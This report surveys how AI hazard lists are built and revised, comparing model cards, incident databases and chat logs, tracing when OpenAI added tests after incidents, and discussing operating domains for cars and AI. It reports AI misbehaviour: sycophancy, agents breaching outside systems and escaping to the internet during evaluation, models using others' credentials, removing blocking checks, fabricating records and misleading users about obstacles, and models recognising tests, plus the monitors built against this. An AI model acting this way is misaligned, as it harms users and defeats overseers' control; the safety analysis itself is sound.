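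The researchers compared these mentions with the 967 risks then in the MIT Repository and with 869 entries in the AI Incident Database, where contributors submit news reports of harm involving AI and volunteers edit them. Where people had not already sorted the material into the seven MIT domains, a language model did so. The table shows what share of each source falls in each of four domains.

| Type of risk | Model cards | MIT Repository | Incidents |
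|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Bias and technical failures together made up about four fifths of the risks developers mentioned and half of the incidents. Developers seldom wrote about deliberate misuse, although fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15 per cent of the incidents.

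Rao and colleagues plausibly call this a blind spot, but their figures show that categories are neglected, not missing. A hazard needs only one mention to be on a list, and malicious use is mentioned many times. They sorted everything into seven existing domains, so their comparison could not have revealed an eighth. The sources also cover different systems. For example, one incident involves a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray and injured workers, which no language-model developer would include on a model card.

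A model card can also name a risk too vaguely to test. The card for one text-to-video model lists the risk that it "outputs realistic faces". A tester who read only that phrase might never think of fraud, though criminals have used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars.

Incident databases are more useful here because each entry starts as a description of a real event, and people can classify the harm later. The OECD uses language models to find incidents in international news, and Rowe and colleagues report that it has collected more than 17,000. But both databases depend heavily on what journalists choose to report. The 869 incidents that Rao and colleagues used came from 4,406 media reports, or about five per incident.

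Journalists prefer sudden events that are easy to describe. In one high-profile case that Rowe and colleagues cite, an agent deleted a company's entire database. A private user who loses a home directory in the same way is unlikely to make the news. Slow harms seldom make the news either, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. The 4 per cent share for social, economic and environmental harm therefore doesn't show that researchers worry about it too much.

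### What developers can find in their logs

Developers can study users' conversations with their chatbots, which outsiders can't normally read. In 2024, Anthropic described Clio, its system for doing this. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model names each group, so analysts can see what people do with the chatbot without reading their messages. Anthropic has since used the same approach for regular reports on how people use Claude at work. Because nobody has to choose the groups in advance, the method is well suited to finding uses that no hazard taxonomy mentions.

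However, Clio protects users by hiding groups that contain too few people or conversations. This hides any kind of harm that occurs only once, and testers need the number of such kinds to estimate the missing mass. Software could count them before hiding them, so that developers would still know how many there were.

Logs can reveal harm that users don't notice. In the trial by Elangovan and colleagues, 44 of the 45 participants agreed that the warnings had made them more aware of potential harms, and 21 picked flattery as something that had become more visible. These are self-reports, but they suggest that many people would never post about flattery because they don't recognise it.

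A log rarely shows what happened after the conversation. Someone who receives bad medical advice may follow it, ignore it or ask a doctor, and the log may look the same in each case. Logs may also be incomplete. The extension did not capture a chatbot's memory, its web searches or files that users had uploaded, and it sometimes flagged a claim as unsupported when the context was only missing. Logs also leave out the people harmed by what a user does with a reply, such as the victim of a scam.

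### Where a harm would show up

The table gives an assessment of where five harms would probably be visible.

| Harm | Posts by users | Conversation logs | Incident databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grief over a discontinued companion | Yes | Rarely, since the conversations stop | Only if enough users protest |
| Flattery that the user doesn't notice | No | Yes | Rarely |
| A scam with a faked video | If the victim realises | The request, but not the loss | If the case is striking |
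| An agent deletes a private user's files | Yes | Yes, if the log includes the agent's actions | Rarely |
| Power concentrated in a few AI companies | Rarely | No | Only through single events |

Combining the records helps with the first four harms, because one record may contain what another lacks. It does little for the fifth, the concentration of power, which experts put on their lists by reasoning about society as a whole. A developer who replaced those lists with data from users would lose it.

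Developers of automated vehicles can more easily establish what happened. A car can record its speed, steering, braking and often video, and in some countries manufacturers must by law report crashes. Engineers and lawyers seldom disagree about whether two cars collided, even when they argue for months about who was to blame. People who judge conversations disagree much more. Two researchers who checked the labels on a sample of Reddit posts for Rowe and colleagues initially agreed on only 72 per cent.

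Physical records also make it easier to find a missing category. A real car, like a simulator, can register an impact with something that nobody listed, and engineers can then check the video and add the object to the list. The car can also record hard braking before a near miss, even if no passenger complains. With a chatbot, somebody must recognise the harm in the text before anyone can add a category for it.

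AI agents fall somewhere in between. An agent that deletes a file or makes a payment leaves a record of the action, as a car does. Some Reddit users complained that an agent had told them a system was working when the agent had never set up part of it. A log of the agent's actions could show whether it had done the setup. It is harder to establish whether a user wanted a file deleted, since that depends on what they asked for and what they meant.

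## How categories were added after deployment

Evidence from posts and logs protects users only if the developer acts on it, for example by adding a test that every later model must go through. OpenAI has published enough about ChatGPT to show when it added several such tests. Most of the evidence in this section therefore comes from OpenAI, and other companies may have added tests faster or slower without publishing the details.

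### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the release on Friday, and by Sunday staff could tell from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

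The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. In one of them, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score used in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make high-scoring replies more likely. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

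OpenAI put the finished model through its usual review. Results from automated tests of its abilities and behaviour were generally good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health, and no test before launch specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial was unlikely to expose sycophancy because one of its measures was thumbs-up ratings, which had also shaped the training.

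Some in-house testers noticed that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against favourable numbers and went ahead with the launch, a decision it later called wrong. Open-ended testing had nearly found the gap, but impressions without a category or score had less influence on the decision than results with both.

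OpenAI did not test its GPT-4o update for sycophancy before release. Researchers at Anthropic had published measurements of sycophancy in December 2022, and OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* concludes that the company released the update prematurely, which seems fair given how much it already knew. A developer who relied on the list by Weidinger and colleagues or on AILuminate would have had less warning, because neither has an entry for sycophancy.

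On 2 May, OpenAI announced that it was adding sycophancy tests to its review. It also committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement. The second change may matter more, because it could block a model with a fault that nobody has named yet. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, also promised more ways for users to try models before release.

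### Emotional reliance and mental health emergencies

OpenAI admitted in its account of 2 May that it had researchers studying another hazard, emotional reliance on chatbots, but that their work was not yet part of its pre-launch checks.

The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests, had described this hazard nine months earlier. Some early testers had used language that suggested a bond with the model, such as a remark about their last day together. OpenAI noted that such relationships might help lonely people but could also reduce users' need for human contact, and said it intended to study the matter further. Emotional reliance was thus also an untested category, although the developer itself had named it. Weidinger and colleagues had warned in 2021 of a closely related hazard, misplaced trust in machines that sound human.

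The system card also suggests why no test followed. More than 100 outside red teamers tried GPT-4o between March and June 2024, and OpenAI used their results to build numerical tests for hazards such as imitating a user's voice. It discussed emotional reliance separately, under effects on society, and wrote that these effects might appear over longer periods. Red teamers can't easily check whether someone will still be seeing friends in six months, as they can check in an afternoon whether a model copies a voice.

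Mental health emergencies such as psychosis and mania have a different history. OpenAI already tested for self-harm, and the health section of the 2024 card reports how well GPT-4o answered medical questions. Neither covers a user whose delusions grow with the chatbot's encouragement. AILuminate and the list by Weidinger and colleagues don't name this hazard either. But in August 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis.

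Two years later, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said that recent cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises had led the company to publish its plans early. It acknowledged that the company's first safeguards had prioritized acute self-harm. As an example of what those safeguards could miss, it described a user who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and believes he can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might take this for play and encourage it. Prompts written for a self-harm category would probably not cover this case, because the user doesn't want to hurt himself.

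The same post described a missing combination, self-harm in long conversations. OpenAI had trained its models since early 2023 not to give instructions for self-harm, but it had learned that this training could become less effective as a conversation grew longer. A model might recommend a suicide hotline at first and then, many messages later, give an answer that broke its rules. OpenAI has since built a set of difficult long conversations to test for this.

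On 27 October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its baseline tests for future models (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores for two versions of ChatGPT's default model, the second with extra training for sensitive conversations. Each score is the share of replies that a language model judged not to break OpenAI's rules.

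| Test category | Version of 15 August | Version of 3 October |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new) | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance (new) | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Self-harm, user's intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| Average of the 11 older categories | 0.81 | 0.86 |

In August, the model did worst on the two hazards that had no baseline test yet. The lowest score in an older category was 0.653, for threatening harassment. OpenAI built all these tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, so the scores don't show how often the model failed in ordinary use. Part of the difference between old and new categories probably comes from this selection, because the older sets may reflect weaknesses that later training had already reduced, whereas the new ones reflect recent failures.

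The size of the improvement is also uncertain. OpenAI used the same written guides to train the model and to define a bad reply, so the October version had in effect been trained for the test. The share of bad replies fell by about 90 per cent on the automated mental health test, while OpenAI estimated a 65 per cent fall in real conversations. Psychiatrists and psychologists who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult mental health conversations found 39 per cent fewer undesired replies, though they agreed on only 71 to 77 per cent of judgements. These figures have different baselines and can't be compared exactly, but all three indicate a real improvement.

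OpenAI also estimated that in a given week, about 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Based on the 500 million weekly users OpenAI had reported in spring 2025, that is 350,000 and 750,000 people a week, with some overlap.

Only 0.01 per cent of messages indicated possible psychosis or mania, so a small random sample would probably contain none. Software can search far more messages than people can read, but false alarms become a problem when the condition is rare. Suppose a detector finds 90 per cent of the affected users and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. If 700 of a million users were affected, the detector would flag 630 of them along with about 10,000 others, so only about 6 per cent of the flagged users would have the condition. OpenAI makes the same point about screening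 for rare diseases and warns that its estimates may change materially.

The two categories stayed in the baseline tests for the next models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published two weeks later, reports that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October model on both. The new model still did better than the August version. OpenAI released it while continuing to investigate, which shows that a small decline on a baseline test need not delay a launch.

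OpenAI later added other kinds of tests for the same hazards. By September 2026, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) described mental health tests in which software simulates a difficult user and replies to the model. The card for the next models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (OpenAI, 2026), adds a section on a benchmark called MentalHealthBench.

### Agents that exceed their task

In July 2026, Hugging Face found that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. The models had been running in an evaluation, with their tendency to refuse hacking tasks reduced. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*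 reports that other admissions followed, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website.

These incidents happened during testing, so the testing itself caused the harm. Unlike a simulated car, which can't injure anyone, an agent in a poorly sealed test environment can reach other people's computers.

The hazard already had several names. In the 2024 card, OpenAI mentioned research on loss of control and tested GPT-4o for "model autonomy". The model failed all 100 trials of tasks related to copying itself and acquiring resources. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, thought the model was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. These tests measured what the model was able to do, but a much more capable model also needs a test of whether it will do such things without permission.

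OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for deciding which dangerous capabilities to track and what safeguards they require, had also addressed the problem. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 revision, credits the new version with giving prominence to misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) during internal use, but calls the proposed safeguards inadequate.

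According to Fortune (2026), safety experts claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had not put the required safeguards in place for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "high" cyber rating. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. The models in the July incident reportedly worked on their own for days. The framework had therefore already covered this combination of abilities, but it left room for dispute about whether a given model had them.

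There was also a gap in monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI admitted nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI already had a category for unauthorised action, but had not covered it in every setting.

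By 18 August, OpenAI had required stronger isolation for programs written by models and extended monitoring to all evaluations and reinforcement learning that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of one) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems. If these report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitors. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

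The system card for GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September. It has sections on whether the model obeys restrictions, heeds warnings, and resists a planted temptation when a hacking problem is difficult. Another section covers agents that look for or respond to messages from other agents when they should not. OpenAI had written in August that it was building on evaluations already under way, so some of these tests may predate July.

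The new controls did not prevent another escape. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, published by the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that on 20 September a model in training gained limited internet access by using a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days and built controls that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

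OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the escape, argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to staff use, and another before public release. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that teams of the company's strongest models now continually try to break out of the research environment.

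OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes the fixed tests in the cards for the GPT-6.2 models, released in November. The tests cover five kinds of failure: circumventing restrictions, misleading users about obstacles, taking improper actions, carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents, and breaking the Model Spec. OpenAI also runs auditor agents that vary a task and its environment to provoke misbehaviour. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and making up records to replace lost ones without telling the user. When a finding exposes a gap in the fixed tests, staff confirm the finding and write a new test.

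OpenAI now has a regular way to add new failures to the list, which it lacked when its testers had doubts about GPT-4o. However, the company acknowledges that its monitors may miss some failures.

Fixed tests may also lose value as models get better at recognising them. OpenAI was somewhat surprised to find that models which often reason about what a test is measuring heeded warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. The test scores were still informative, because models that did better on the test also tended to do better in use. But the newest models may be harder to assess. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor.

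### From warning to test

The table lists an early public warning for each hazard, though it may not be the first. The agent tests began no later than the date shown.

| Hazard | Early public warning | Triggering event | Testing began | Delay after warning | Delay after event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | December 2022, research at Anthropic | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Between May and August 2025 | About 2½ years | 1 week to 4 months |
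| Emotional reliance | August 2024, GPT-4o card | No single event; OpenAI cited users in crisis in August 2025 | October 2025 | Nearly 15 months | 2 months |
| Non-suicidal mental health emergencies | August 2023, Østergaard | The same cases | October 2025 | 2 years and 2 months | 2 months |
| Agents exceeding their task | August 2024, loss of control in the GPT-4o card | Hugging Face incident, July 2026 | By September 2026 | At most about 2 years | Less than 2 months, if the tests were new |

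Some of these dates depend on what counts as testing. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave poor responses in mental health emergencies at least 25 per cent less often than GPT-4o, so it must have been measuring them in some form before October. The table uses the date the hazard joined the baseline tests, because every new model had to be tested for it from then on. For sycophancy, OpenAI announced the tests in May and reported lower levels in GPT-5 by late August, so the date falls somewhere in that range.

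The tests came within months of the event, but a year or more after the warnings. OpenAI might have acted even without the event, since it was already researching emotional reliance. The table includes only hazards that later caused trouble, and a developer that built a test for every risk in the MIT repository would spend much of its effort on harms that never occur. A long delay after an outsider's warning is therefore weak evidence of carelessness. The case for criticism is stronger for emotional reliance, because OpenAI had seen signs of it among its own testers.

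### Lists that grew, merged and shrank

Llama Guard, Meta's freely available filter for chatbot inputs and outputs, began in December 2023 with six categories. The second version, in April 2024, used 11 of the 13 categories on MLCommons's first list. Meta left out elections and defamation because a filter would need current facts to judge whether a claim was false. The third version, in July 2024, added those two and the misuse of tools that run code, for a total of 14. The fourth version kept the same 14 categories.

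Fewer hazards were new than the increase from six to 14 suggests. The first version had separate categories for illegal weapons and controlled drugs, which the second moved into nonviolent crimes. Llama Guard also kept elections separate after MLCommons merged them into another category. A developer who compared the two lists by name might therefore think MLCommons had stopped testing for election advice.

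In 2024, OpenAI's framework had four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and model autonomy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved long-range autonomy to a lower tier for risks still under study and removed persuasion altogether.

Persuasion was the only one of the four categories in which GPT-4o had rated above "low". Its political articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but they did better in three of 12 comparisons, just enough for a "medium" rating. In a separate trial of its voice, a conversation with the model shifted opinions 65 per cent as much as one with a person, and a week later the effect had almost disappeared.

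OpenAI's five criteria for a tracked category require the risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Persuasion is evidently measurable, so it probably failed one of the other criteria. The last criterion would exclude harms that build up slowly and can be reversed, including most emotional reliance. OpenAI can still cover such harms in its baseline tests, but doing so doesn't trigger the framework's stricter safeguards.

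In Fortune (2025), Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe suggested that OpenAI might now regard persuasion as a problem for society and regulators, or deal with it through its other policies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad overall that the company had updated the framework, but objected that it had also dropped the requirement to safety-test fine-tuned models (models adapted with extra training).

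OpenAI published the revision, which dropped the persuasion tests, on 15 April 2025, nine days before it began releasing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Those tests might not have caught the sycophancy, because they measured whether survey participants changed their political views, and a model could flatter users without affecting that score.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction by adding harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. It defined the danger as a model that could be misused to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Two of the largest developers thus treated closely related hazards differently within six months, but their decisions don't show whether the hazard had become more or less serious.

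A list can also change without getting longer or shorter. OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026, reorganising it around five values, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the old and new lists of where risk comes from. The old list had misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. The new one still has three entries because it combines the first two as failures originating with the model and splits the third by whether the instructions come from users and developers or from outsiders. thezvi would keep misaligned goals separate from execution errors, which makes sense for testing, since a model that misunderstands a restriction needs a different remedy from one that ignores it.

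### What prompted the changes

The evidence that reported injuries prompted new tests is strongest for the mental health tests, because OpenAI cited people in crisis when it explained its plans. For the sycophancy tests, it cited user feedback and the behaviour it had observed. It mentioned possible dangers to mental health but no particular injury.

New capabilities account for other changes. Meta added its category for code tools to cover models that can call them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that Astra needed stronger safeguards because it was the company's first model to reach the "critical" cyber level, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI changed only the model's rating within an existing category. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still uses the same three tracked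 categories as the April 2025 framework, although OpenAI had announced in August that it would revise the framework. By then there were tests and controls for agents that exceed their task, but no tracked category for them.

The influence of law is harder to establish. The EU Code named harmful manipulation in July 2025, two months before Google DeepMind added it, and Google had agreed to sign the Code. This timing is consistent with a legal motive, but Google DeepMind described the change as growing out of its own research on manipulation. Both could have contributed.

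In November 2026, OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems. It said the arrangement supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. ITPro describes this as an admission that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act, which goes further than the statement it quotes. California had sued OpenAI that week, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The lawsuit is unlikely to have caused the agreements, since four such contracts would normally take more than a few days to negotiate. The threat of legal action may have contributed earlier, however. One of the four organisations, Transluce, will examine what OpenAI's own alignment tests leave out.

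## Limiting where the system may be used

A developer who can't list every danger can try to reduce their number by limiting where the system is used. If a car never drives in snow, its makers don't need to test how it brakes on snow, or how it handles snow combined with any other condition. Engineers state these limits in the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions the system is designed for. The limit protects people only if the car detects when it has started to snow.

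### Declaring the domain and noticing its edge

An automated valet drives a car from a drop-off point to a free parking space. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) derive its ODD by starting with a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and tracing its causes. Fog and a low sun affect what the car can detect, a wet surface affects how fast it can brake, and speed makes both problems worse. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance then give each condition a unit and a set of ranges. For example, heavy rain begins at 0.77 centimetres an hour, and the thickest grade of fog means visibility below 60 metres. A computer can check a limit such as "visibility ≥ 60 m" against a measurement at any moment.

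Software can also learn the limits from simulated drives, but a person has to check the results. In Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance's example, one rule excludes speeds above 43.79 km/h in certain light and fog, while another allows speeds above 56.64 km/h in the same conditions if the rain stays below a limit.

Some edges of an ODD are much easier to detect than others. The robotaxi company Waymo files its ODD with the state of California, and its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) describes the ODD partly by road type and partly by areas on a map. A car that knows its position can tell whether it is inside such an area, but it needs a sensor to detect rain. To recognise roadworks, it has to interpret cones, signs and closed lanes, using the same learned perception that the ODD is meant to keep within conditions it can handle.

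Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, insist that engineers show how accurately a car can tell which domain it is in. They suggest dividing the domain into "micro-ODDs", each with its own simple backup system. In dense traffic, the backup might be a forward radar that triggers emergency braking. On a motorway, it might use cameras that look further ahead and reduce the speed earlier. A separate detector would select the backup, and Bloomfield and Rushby think this task might be simple enough to do without AI.

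Once a car detects that it is leaving its domain, someone or something has to take over. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* describes the rules for this in a new United Nations regulation. Some systems rely on a "fallback user" to resume control on request, and the car must first check that this person is ready. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a safe and controlled state. A robotaxi has no fallback user on board, so it must do this alone. Stopping isn't always safe. *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S* (Anderson, 2026) reports that one Waymo car stopped in the middle of a flooded road during floods in San Francisco in November 2026.

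The UN's vehicle forum adopted its framework for driverless cars on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One part of the framework, a draft regulation on vehicle approval, will take effect unless more than a fifth of governments object within six months from 30 July (United Nations, 2026).

A domain can also shrink at short notice. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes temporary no-go zones around public safety incidents, which driverless cars must not enter and must leave if they are already inside. (The DMV is the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.)

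### Widening the domain, and retreating

Engineers often start with a small domain and enlarge it. Any enlargement may undermine earlier safety work, so they need to know which parts to redo. *ODD Change Management*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, describes software that links each safety requirement to the features of the environment it depends on. If a warehouse vehicle moves onto public roads, for example, warehouse workers and pedestrians both count as "humans at risk", so engineers can begin with the requirements they already have for workers.

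Regulators may also set a minimum amount of testing. FreightWaves' *California's long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end* reports that the state's December 2025 draft rules required 500,000 miles of driverless testing across a truck's intended ODD, on top of earlier tests with a safety driver. This mileage is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because by the rule of three, a truck that completed it without a serious failure could still have one about every 167,000 miles.

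Waymo carried employees and guests on freeways for more than a year, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, before admitting paying passengers in November 2025 in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Later that month, the California DMV allowed Waymo to operate in nearly all of Southern California and a much larger part of Northern California than before (CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) has a map). The areas were the only part of the ODD that had changed since March. The California Public Utilities Commission then had to approve a passenger safety plan for the larger domain, and did so in August 2026 (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).

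At the freeway launch, Waymo engineering director Pierre Kreitmann said that construction and police activity can be different on freeways (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Waymo's cars had trouble with both within a year. The company paused freeway rides in May 2026, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles because their software had failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones. Freeway rides resumed in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says* (2026).

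On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other cities, and that the construction zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

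The coarse limit, keeping the cars off freeways, worked well here. Freeways are on the map, so the DMV could remove them with one order while city service continued, and the cars could comply without recognising anything new. The finer limit, keeping the cars out of closed construction zones, failed repeatedly because a car has to recognise such a zone before it can avoid it. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the November incidents came despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action.

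Floods caused a similar problem. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) claims that its cars handle rain, fog and sandstorms, and describes plans for snow. In April 2026, one of the cars drove onto a flooded road in Texas and ended up in a creek. A car can be well within its limits for rain and still meet water too deep to drive through.

Withdrawing a system from a setting also makes it harder to gather evidence that it can safely return. The DMV will lift the ban when Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, but the ban covers driverless testing as well as passenger service. Waymo continues to test on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, which is safer but yields less evidence about how the cars drive on their own.

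### Khlaaf's operating domain for AI

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf, then at the security firm Trail of Bits, proposes an ODD for AI systems in general. She objects that most audits examine a model's general properties without stating what the model is for. A general model has so many possible applications, each with its own risks, that she calls evaluating its safety intractable unless somebody first defines an operating envelope. She compares this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design for particular requirements and no procedure exists for certifying a "generic" vehicle.

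A complete assessment is intractable, though partial ones are possible. AILuminate, for example, compares general chatbots on twelve hazards, regardless of where people will use them. But a hospital can't learn from its grades how much risk it would take by giving one of those chatbots to patients. Khlaaf makes this point to a US government agency in *Trail of Bits's Response to NTIA AI Accountability RFC*, where she writes that a claim about a system may be true only within a stated scope. She also argues that legislators and regulators should help decide how much risk is acceptable.

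She is impatient with lists of possible harms. She thinks the list by Weidinger and colleagues, for example, leaves out how a harm applies to a particular system, how likely it is, what it leads to, and how an assessor would find it. She also criticises a framework she co-wrote a year earlier, because its list of hazard sources was too general to work from. Her criticism of Weidinger and colleagues is a little harsh, since they wanted to map a field rather than assess a product, but it is fair when a developer treats such a list as a test plan.

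Under her method, assessors choose one application and go through five categories, asking what hazards could arise from each and from interactions between them. They must consider every category, even those that seem to carry no risk. Her template contains one completed entry, for software that detects skin cancer. The software's training data represent some groups poorly, so it may misclassify a cancer on non-white skin as harmless.

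A medical chatbot could have an entry of the same kind. Suppose a clinic offers adult patients a chatbot that answers questions about common medicines. A woman who is 30 weeks pregnant asks what to take for back pain and doesn't mention her pregnancy. The chatbot recommends ibuprofen, which doctors generally advise against at that stage because it can harm the baby.

| Khlaaf's category | What it covers | Entry for the clinic's chatbot |
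|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | 17 areas, such as health, finance and law | Health: advice on common medicines |
| Users and agents | Everyone involved, including end users, people whose data the model uses, and people who check its output | A patient, with no clinician reading the reply |
| Vector | The part of the system where the hazard arises, such as a sensor, the training data or the interface | Input data: the message omits the pregnancy |
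| Protected characteristics | 19 traits, such as race, age and disability | Pregnancy |
| Assets | What the organisation could lose, such as data, money or computing power | Money, if the clinic has to compensate the family |

The entry also needs a risk rating. Khlaaf rates severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and frequency from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Her skin-cancer example gets 2B. For the chatbot, harm to a baby could be catastrophic and the mistake might be occasional, which gives 1C. If the clinic makes the chatbot ask about pregnancy before it recommends any painkiller, the mistake might become remote but would be just as severe, which gives 1D.

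These letters are guesses. Khlaaf leaves estimating frequency to future research, because engineers can't derive a learned model's failure rate from its design. The clinic could still start by simulating 300 varied conversations of this kind. If the improved chatbot asked about pregnancy in all of them, the rule of three would put its failure rate below about 1 per cent for similar conversations. Bloomfield and Rushby think statistically valid testing might provide enough confidence for some systems with a specific function and modest hazards, though they say typical AI benchmarks don't qualify. The clinic knows who its patients are, so it can choose test conversations that resemble theirs.

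AILuminate would miss this mistake if the chatbot had added "but check with your doctor", since its rule on medical advice requires only a disclaimer. Khlaaf's method is more likely to find it because the assessor has to consider medicines and pregnancy together.

Her ODD nevertheless limits use less than a car's does, because most of its categories have no permitted values and she doesn't explain how a chatbot would detect that a conversation had left the domain. The table includes pregnancy because it affects the risk, not because the chatbot should stop working when a user is pregnant. The table is a good worksheet for finding hazards, but the clinic still has to set the limits itself, for example by restricting the chatbot to adults and nonprescription medicines.

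### From one product to a general assistant

Such a boundary is realistic for the clinic's chatbot. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that when a system has a specific function, engineers can anticipate its hazards from that function and its setting. They write that a medical system has no need to query its language model about chemical weapons or hacking and should be unable to do so. However, a narrow purpose doesn't keep out hostile users. Microsoft built its chatbot Tay for playful conversation on Twitter, and in less than a day users had taught it to post racist messages. Bloomfield and Rushby think Microsoft should have anticipated this.

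A general assistant is harder to confine than a driving system because people want to use it for many different tasks. The same person may want help with a tax return, a poem and a rash, and a developer who allowed only one of these uses would be selling a different product. Topics are also harder to detect than rain or road type. A user who asks which doses are lethal can claim, truthfully or not, to be writing a crime novel.

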